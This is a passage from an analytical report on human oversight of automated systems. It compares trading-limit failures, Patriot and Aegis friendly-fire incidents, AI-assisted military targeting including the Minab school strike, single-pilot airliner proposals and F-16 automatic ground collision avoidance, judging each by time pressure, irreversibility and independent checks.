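Citigroup's New York desk had imposed a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. The limit was $4 billion shortly before the London error, and the FCA concluded that a limit of this kind would have stopped the whole order. If a trader typed dollars into the units field again, at $7,684 per unit, the New York limit would block the order only if the intended amount was more than about $520,000. An intended sale of $500,000 would become a $3.8 billion basket, which the limit would allow. A lower limit would catch more of these mistakes but also block more genuine orders.

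The firm also has to choose the right quantity to limit. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. Knight needed a limit on its total position, or a check that outgoing orders matched incoming ones. An AI system that made a thousand small bad trades would need the same kind of limit. If it lost money slowly by misjudging prices, a position limit might never trip, and the firm would also need a limit on losses.

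Somebody still has to choose the limits and keep them up to date. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order when the share price moved by 5 percent. Its staff raised this to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it for two years, so on the day of the error the control suspended only 8 orders. A limit that traders can raise themselves is also not an independent check. In another part of the bank, traders changed a limit on quote size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases.

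People can do this work well because they have days for it, whereas they are less suited to watching for an error they must stop within seconds. They should also decide when trading may resume after a limit has stopped it.

| Condition | Knight in 2012 | Citigroup in 2022 | Either firm with tested hard limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Absent before the market opened, present afterwards | Present once selling began | Present only for errors below the limits |
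| Lone operator | Present during the installation, absent during the trading | Present in practice, because neither monitoring team reacted in time | May remain |
| Irreversibility | 3, because shareholders and other traders bore losses that nobody repaid | 3, for investors who sold during the fall | 2, if the limits keep losses small enough to repay |
| No independent second check | Present | Present for the basket's total value | Absent, if traders cannot change the limits |
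| Verdict | Change the setting first | Change the setting first | Allow |

Time pressure and irreversibility together would normally rule out a use, but both firms could have avoided that combination cheaply. Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London 11 days after the error. A firm should have such limits in place before it starts trading automatically. It should also send an extremely large test order through the whole chain, with the exchange connection switched off and one price feed down, and confirm that the order stops.

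## Missile defence and target selection in war

A trading firm can limit its losses from a mistake, but a military that hits the wrong aircraft or building cannot undo the deaths it causes. In missile defence, the attacker determines how long a crew has to decide whether to fire, and it may be only a minute. Planners choosing targets for an air campaign mostly set their own schedule and often work weeks ahead.

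### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary.

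Patriot was deployed in that war to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defense at missiles that home in on radar. In March its software classified a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait as one of these radar-homing missiles. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, and they fired, killing both airmen.

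US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time, but that was only part of the explanation. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how commanders responded to the Tornado incident. They wanted a second look before any battery fired, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

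In April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. The director did not know, or forgot in the rush, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. After launch, the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F-18. The Defense Science Board counts the pilot among the three dead, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

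The standby rule was a sensible safeguard, but the order to get ready for a second look also removed the only thing preventing a launch. An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A rare error in a crowded sky

Patriot's software made few mistakes relative to the number of aircraft around it. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But the batteries engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 targets (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. If they had engaged 900 real missiles and the same two aircraft, the share would have been 0.2 percent.

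As with the face-recognition van, when real targets are rare, even a low error rate can make many of the alarms false, but here a false alarm can lead to a missile launch rather than a conversation. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

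Nobody outside the battery was well placed to catch the error. The board found that the links between Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar planes were much weaker than people assumed, and that a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification system, and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors may be the best of these measures because they work even when a crew has no time to think.

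### What the Army did with the warnings

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Early studies found the mode unsuitable for the lower, busier air in which Patriot works, but the Army used it anyway after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, which had no effect. A specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later said that the paper had predicted everything.

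Meanwhile, the Army had cut its crews' training and experience. A 2003 Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that officers' skill at tracking other air traffic had deteriorated because of 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. One general described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

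After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This provided an independent check, but getting permission took too long to stop most ballistic missiles, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Army later added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script, and that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations. These are the views of one insider who had been ignored, but the Defense Science Board's account of the war supports most of them.

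### The Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, on July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with software that tracks targets and can fire at them automatically.

The captain of the Vincennes, not the software, made the decision to fire. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and sent radio warnings, which went unanswered. Some crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, although Aegis data showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

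The Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong. The Vincennes crew misread correct information from Aegis, which displayed the altitude as a number on a small screen and did not show whether it was rising or falling. Better automation would not have helped the Vincennes crew much unless it also made the altitude easier to see.

The captain of the nearby frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because F-14s were not known to carry serious anti-ship weapons. But the procedure did not require the crew of the Vincennes to ask for his assessment.

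### Whether organization made the difference

In *Army of None*, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre uses the later history of Aegis to argue that organization matters more than technology. He writes that Aegis crews treat their automation as fallible. They decide in advance which threats the software may handle and how automatically, test those settings before using them, and can block every launch with a physical key. The Patriot community also had powerful automation, but it turned on the automatic mode and trusted it.

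*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, makes the same comparison but is more cautious. It concludes that training and procedures can reduce automation bias, but mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

The evidence that the Navy's changes worked is too weak to support the argument. After 1988 the Navy paid for years of research on displays and team training, and the researchers reported better decisions in simulators. No Aegis ship has shot down another airliner since, but for most of that time these ships rarely had to decide whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft, so they would probably have avoided another such shootdown even with poor procedures.

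The first long test came in the Red Sea, where Navy ships fired at hundreds of drones and missiles from late 2023. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, and fired at another F/A-18. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. Navy investigators blamed, among other things, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the habit of firmly challenging bad decisions that was supposed to distinguish the Aegis community.

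One friendly aircraft lost in hundreds of engagements is still far better than two in 11. The Navy's training may explain some of that gap, but much of it could come from having more real threats in the sky, as the calculation for Patriot shows. Scharre's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Organization affects how often crews make these errors, but a good organization can lose its habits, so a reputation earned in the 1990s does not prove that today's crew is ready.

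*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation. It argues that both the reliability theorists and their critics start their analysis too late, because the important choices come when a military specifies and buys the software. Operators usually don't try a system until it is too expensive to change. Hawley recalled that an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot interface by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface because it had already paid for it.

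The F-18 case fits this view, since a better-designed system would not fire when ordered to get ready. It also fits Scharre's, since a better-trained director would have known what the order did. The two explanations differ mainly in the remedy they imply. The Army can fix a system it already owns if training is decisive, but it has to refuse the system before buying it if the decisive factor is design.

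### When it is right to fire

A crew that waits for certainty can also get people killed. In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception. According to *Machine Failing*, engineers knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

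Firing saves lives on average when the probability that an attack is real exceeds the triage threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*). Here *L* is the number of deaths an attack would cause, and *C* is the number a mistaken shootdown would cause.

| Decision | Deaths if the attack is real and nobody fires | Deaths if the target is friendly or civilian | Certainty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, missile sure to hit a barracks | 28 | 2 | 7% |
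| Patriot, missile with a one-in-ten chance of hitting it | 2.8 | 2 | 42% |
| The Vincennes, facing an attack like the one on the frigate Stark in 1987 | 37 | 290 | 89% |

In 2003, nine of Patriot's targets, or 82 percent, were real missiles. On this crude count, leaving the batteries on did more good than turning them off, even with the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board called the missile defense a substantial success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The crew of the Vincennes needed far more certainty before firing, because if their radar track wasn't hostile, it was most likely a passenger plane.

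The calculation leaves out a lot, including the possibility of losing a whole ship. A captain cannot do it while under fire from boats, but the Navy could do it beforehand and set a stricter rule for any track that begins at a civilian airport.

Hawley's case for automation also depends on how many missiles arrive at once. When there are many, operators who insist on approving every shot may fall behind and stop too few of them. An unchecked machine can then be better than a checked one.

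### Twenty seconds per name

An army drawing up a list of people to kill is not under the time pressure that an incoming missile creates. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

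The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army can tell which account is more accurate. Records of how long each review lasted and how often analysts rejected a name would do much to settle the question.

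If the officers are right, the review could have caught very few of the system's errors. Checking that a target is male reveals a mistake when the system has picked a woman or a child, but not when it has picked a man with no connection to Hamas, which is the more likely error. If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check.

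The army could have reviewed the names properly. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,170 hours, which 50 analysts working 40 hours a week could finish in a little over three weeks. Even ten minutes may be too short, but the comparison shows that much of the time pressure came from the army's own choices. Some targets do move, and an officer who has just located a commander may have only minutes to act. That is a reason to confirm the person's location quickly, but analysts could have checked the person's identity days earlier.

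### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System. By the end of the first month, they had struck 13,000. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps officers choose what to hit.

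That first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. A teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 students, replacing an earlier official figure of 168.

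The school had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and the school with its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but nobody transferred the finding to the target database.

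So the evidence of the error had existed for about ten years. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform carried alerts that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). As with the Citigroup trader's warnings, the user could override these alerts.

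Staff cuts may have contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal review blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had fallen on the office meant to protect civilians. Its staff, unlike officers under orders to produce targets, would have had a reason to ask what stood next to a naval base.

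### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) and other coverage describe what "a Pentagon investigation found", but these accounts rely on what officials told reporters. The accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated, and less is known about what the AI did.

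The military learned the main facts quickly. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary finding, reached within two weeks, that the United States had fired the missile. Cohen reported that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted an investigation in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. An official said that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the demands for its release in July, when President Trump was saying that there might never be a conclusive report.

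Central Command had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. Officials told CNN that the investigation replaced it, while other sources said that both could have gone ahead. Those sources added that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from the people involved. The campaign was still going on, so commanders were choosing new targets without being able to use these findings, the clearest lesson available. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

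### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Outdated data can cause deadly targeting errors even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the databases used to check the target did not have the embassy's current location.

According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true in the narrow sense that the software displayed what was in the database. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that the company did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

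Amodei's first point is not very reassuring, since the humans who made the final decision are also said to have ignored the warnings. His second point matters to anyone who expects a developer to act as a check, because a company that cannot find out how its model contributed to a strike cannot correct the model or withdraw it from that use.

AI probably caused harm by increasing the number of decisions, which is *N* in the formula for expected harm. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign that strikes 100 sites will probably hit none by mistake, while one that strikes 13,000 will hit about 13. Faster software also leaves people less time to review each target unless commanders add reviewers, so *m* is likely to rise along with *N*.

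### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to move fast. Surprise lasts only hours, and a missile launcher destroyed on the first morning cannot fire at a city or a base that evening. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A two-hour review may give a truck-mounted launcher enough time to drive away before it can be struck.

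A naval base stays in one place, so a strike on it can wait while analysts check the target. The United States chose the date of the attack, and its officials had been developing targets in Iran for years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that hundreds of locations were added to potential target lists in the last weeks before the attack. If checking a fixed site against new images takes two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. Commanders could have delayed strikes on any remaining sites by a few days so that analysts could finish.

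Crews would have moved equipment out of some fixed sites in those days. That may be reason enough not to delay a strike on an air-defense radar on the first night. The benefit of hitting a building beside a minor naval base that morning is less clear. Axios reported that by July Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

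So planners could sort targets by whether they move. Striking a fixed site should require recent images, a search for nearby schools and hospitals, and approval from a reviewer who has looked at those images rather than at Maven's summary. If the intelligence is older than a set limit, the software should block the strike, and the commander who wants it should not be able to override the block. For a moving target, only the review of its location can be shortened.

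### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a deployment gate for weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive dates from 2012, and the latest published version appears to be from January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

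Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must pass realistic tests and complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't complete it within those limits, they must stop or ask for new instructions. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

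The limits on time and area are the strongest part because they cap the harm from an error that nobody notices. They address the concern in Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) about how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control.

But the senior review would not have caught any of the failures described here. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks, which covers Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles. Maven and systems like Lavender recommend targets and leave the firing to people, so they are not autonomous weapons. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, no maximum age for the intelligence, and no rule about who may dismiss a warning.

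"Appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. The Pentagon defends this by pointing out, correctly, that a ship under missile attack and a planned raid call for different amounts of control. But Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that developers may interpret an undefined standard loosely. Patriot had been under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, and developers felt they had met it if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

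*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying military AI before the Pentagon signs a contract. It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot interface supports that argument, but Minab is a partial exception because the targeting platform had the right warning and the commanders had the power to act on it. Certification would help there only if it also covered who can switch a warning off.

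### Verdicts on the battlefield

| Condition | Patriot in automatic mode, 2003 | Aegis on the Vincennes, 1988 | Lavender, as the officers describe it | Maven, as used for the Minab strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Present | Present | Present, but mostly chosen | Present, but chosen |
| Lone operator | Present in effect, because the battery was cut off | Absent | Present if one officer approved each name | Absent |
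| Irreversibility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No independent second check | Present | Present, because nobody had to ask the Sides | Present | Present, because commanders could bypass the warnings |
| Verdict | Rule out among friendly aircraft, allow against a missile barrage | Change the setting first | Change the setting first | Change the setting first |

Whether to rule out automatic fire by Patriot depends on which aircraft are nearby. In a crowded sky, an error can do irreversible harm, and the battery cannot extend the minute available to catch it. If commanders keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area, a false track is much less likely to kill someone, and automatic fire is then the best protection the troops have. An Aegis ship near an airport can usually set different rules in advance for missiles and aircraft, letting the software fire at fast, low missiles but requiring a second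 ship's opinion before anyone fires at an aircraft.

If the Israeli army's description of Lavender is accurate, analysts already provide the independent check, and the army's records would show this. If the officers' description is accurate, the army should not have allowed any strike based on a 20-second review.

The Pentagon could test the Maven arrangement without waiting for a war. Before an exercise, examiners from outside the command would plant a few hundred outdated entries in the target list, including former military buildings that are now schools and clinics. The planners would work at the pace they intend to keep in a real campaign, and the examiners would count how many of those buildings the planners approve as targets.

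## Aviation: single-pilot airliners and automatic collision avoidance

An airliner's two pilots check each other's work, and either can take over. Manufacturers want to let one of them sleep during the cruise, but a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping both on duty. Meanwhile, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with software that takes the controls when a crash is moments away, which leaves no time for anyone to check its decision. The Air Force credits the software with saving 12 pilots.

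### One pilot flying, one asleep

Airbus and Dassault Aviation proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) to reduce the number of pilots carried on long flights. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but one could fly alone at other times. According to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023), the proposal barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. At the time, EASA thought limited solo flying might begin as early as 2027.

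The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and they plan to add sensors that detect an incapacitated pilot. They can also point out that European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone. The proposed solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, about three times as long.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a survey of European pilots, industry interviews and two simulator experiments, and identifies three main problems.

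First, a lone pilot may become incapacitated without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot, who may notice sweating or an illogical input and can ask a question. One manufacturer suggested regular visits by the cabin crew. Crew who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a collapsed pilot, and might miss one who was merely confused. Cargo flights have no cabin crew. Tiredness may be a more common problem than collapse. In one experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

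The second problem is sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. If the pilot at the controls collapsed just after a cabin crew visit, the aircraft could be without a fully alert pilot for 50 minutes. But after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

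The third is the loss of cross-checking. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A single case doesn't show how often this would happen, but the second pilot is there to catch this kind of error.

One result favored the manufacturers. Crews who had just cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment doesn't show how a crew would cope if the fire woke the resting pilot.

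Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", a weaker claim than saying the proposal is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the equipment that would replace the second pilot, so they could not judge how well it would work. A company that keeps a design secret, even for commercial reasons, can't expect a regulator to count that design as a safeguard. This is Dietterich's stricter rule in practice, with the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

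### What has happened since

EASA has paused its work on single-pilot operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. The rulemaking task that began as *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* now covers "smart cockpits", and the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists it as on hold. Manufacturers can still return with a better cockpit.

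In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign against the proposal, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Its members have jobs at stake, but their main argument, that two pilots can check each other and take over from each other, matches the study's findings.

In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to exempt some Cessna Citation business jets from the requirement for two pilots, on certain conditions. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency had no data at the time showing that flying with one pilot was less safe, and it expected the exemptions to produce relevant data. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it was withdrawing the exemptions after a review found widespread noncompliance with their terms.

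According to a summary attached to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026), the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two, and some training providers had falsified records. Two aviation groups have asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Their request is reasonable, because people who fly their own jets alone may have less experience than professional crews, which could explain part of the gap. By October, the FAA was open to restoring solo flying through extra training and possible changes to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). But if the training records were false, some of the training meant to keep solo flying safe never took place, and the FAA took decades to act on the problem.

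### One controller at two workstations

Air traffic control has the same weakness when one person has to do the work of two. On the night of July 1, 2002, two controllers were on duty in Zurich for the Swiss company Skyguide, and one went to rest at about 21:15. The rules required two people at work, but Skyguide had relaxed this requirement for quiet periods at night, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Like the sleeping pilot in the manufacturers' proposal, the resting controller was close by but could not see what was happening.

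The remaining controller had to run two workstations, with separate radar screens and radio frequencies. According to the Aviation Safety Network, for the last five minutes the controller paid more attention to an Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Meanwhile, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany.

Zurich's conflict alert, which should warn a controller when two aircraft get too close, was degraded that night. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* describes it as not functioning. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alert at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich but could not get a connection. The aircraft collided 128 seconds after the alert, which would have been enough time for a short call and an instruction to one of the crews. The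 Zurich controller gave the first instruction less than a minute before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry.

Light traffic would not be enough to justify Skyguide's staffing. Two urgent tasks can arrive together even when the average workload is low, and a resting colleague can help only if somebody has time to fetch them.

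### One instruction to climb, another to descend

Both aircraft carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which works without help from the ground. When two aircraft get dangerously close, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

The Tupolev's TCAS issued a "climb" instruction at about the same time as the controller ordered its crew to descend. In the BFU's cockpit transcript, one crew member pointed out, "It says climb", and another said, "He is guiding us down." The Tupolev descended, and so did the Boeing, whose crew were following their own TCAS instruction. The controller could not see either TCAS instruction and also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was "at 2 o'clock" when it was at about 10 o'clock, according to Flight International.

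The collision happened because each crew followed a different source. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, and probably also if both had ignored it, since the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the inquiry also blamed ambiguous international rules on responding to TCAS.

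TCAS was an independent second check, and it gave the right instructions in time. It failed to prevent the collision because the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow TCAS over the controller. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else. Any organization that adds a second check to an AI system needs a similar rule, known to everyone in advance, for what to do when the check and the system give conflicting results.

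### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory says the collision avoidance system it developed can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

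The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. It uses a simulation of the F-16 to predict the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

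Air Combat Command describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G (eight times the force of gravity). The F-16 was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS leveled its wings and pulled up at 5 G. The instructor saw what was happening, but the student could not have woken in time to recover. By the laboratory's count, Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. A few of the pilots who were conscious might have recovered at the last instant without it.

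### Why it waits so long

A simplified calculation, which ignores the time needed to roll upright, shows why the software acts so late:

height lost in the pull-up = (*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*)

Here *v* is the aircraft's speed, *a* is the acceleration that bends its path upward, and *θ* is the angle of the dive. At 250 meters per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 G pull-up provides about 4 G of useful acceleration, because gravity offsets the rest. The aircraft loses about 470 meters before it levels off. With a safety margin of 50 meters, the software would act at 520 meters.

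The aircraft loses about 177 meters of height every second, so a pilot who needs two seconds to react would need a warning at about 870 meters, well before the software acts at 520 meters. A pilot making a deliberate attack might well dive below 870 meters and still be in full control. Waiting until 520 meters keeps the software from interrupting that pilot, but it leaves too little time for anyone to review the software's action.

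*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, even though the system exists to save lives. A false activation takes control from a pilot who is flying close to the ground on purpose, and pilots who experienced this often would probably switch the system off.

An F-16 pilot quoted by SOFREP reported three nuisance activations of the collision avoidance system in 1,000 flying hours, along with complaints from pilots who were firing at ground targets, and called it "by no means a perfect system". At that rate, a fleet that flew 100,000 hours a year would have 300 nuisance activations and at most two or three real rescues. About 99 percent of activations would then be false, a larger share than among the alerts in South Wales Police's early trial. This is acceptable because an unneeded pull-up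 usually only spoils an attack run. It could do more harm under enemy fire or close to another aircraft, so it matters that a conscious pilot can override the system.

### Terms for an exemption

Auto GCAS combines time pressure with irreversible harm, which would normally rule it out, and it has no independent second check. The Air Force was still right to deploy it. Another automatic system could reasonably claim the same exemption if it meets all of these terms:

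- It can take only one narrow action, and taking that action by mistake does little harm.
- Serious harm is nearly certain if it does not act.
- Its developers have tested it exhaustively in the conditions where it will operate, and have counted unnecessary activations as well as rescues.
- A person who is able to act can override it.

Most pilots who don't need the automatic pull-up are awake and can use the override to cancel it. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, but does need the pull-up.

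Patriot's automatic mode fails the first term when friendly aircraft are nearby, because a mistaken launch can kill their crews. MCAS, the software on Boeing's 737 Max that pushed the nose down after false readings from a single sensor, also fails it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An override cannot make up for a dangerous automatic action. The pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, but first they had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was diving.

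Exhaustive testing also delays systems that could save lives. Engineers began developing this technology in the 1980s, but the Air Force did not start fitting it to its F-16s until September 2014. Two F-16 pilots flew into the ground in the next three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the pilot SOFREP quoted wished the system had arrived in 2011. Developers should therefore test quickly, but releasing a system that often took the controls by mistake could also have killed people, and might have led pilots to reject it.

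A system must qualify for the exemption separately for each action. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes an extension that also avoids collisions between aircraft. This is harder than avoiding the ground because another aircraft can turn, so the extension needs its own tests.

### Verdicts in the air

| Condition | One-pilot cruise in today's airliners | Zurich control center, 2002 | Auto GCAS |
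| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Present in some emergencies, such as a loss of cabin pressure | Present in the last two minutes | Present by design |
| Lone operator | Present for up to 150 minutes | Present | Present, and the pilot may be unconscious |
| Irreversibility | 5 | 5 | 5 if it fails to act, usually 0 or 1 for an unneeded pull-up |
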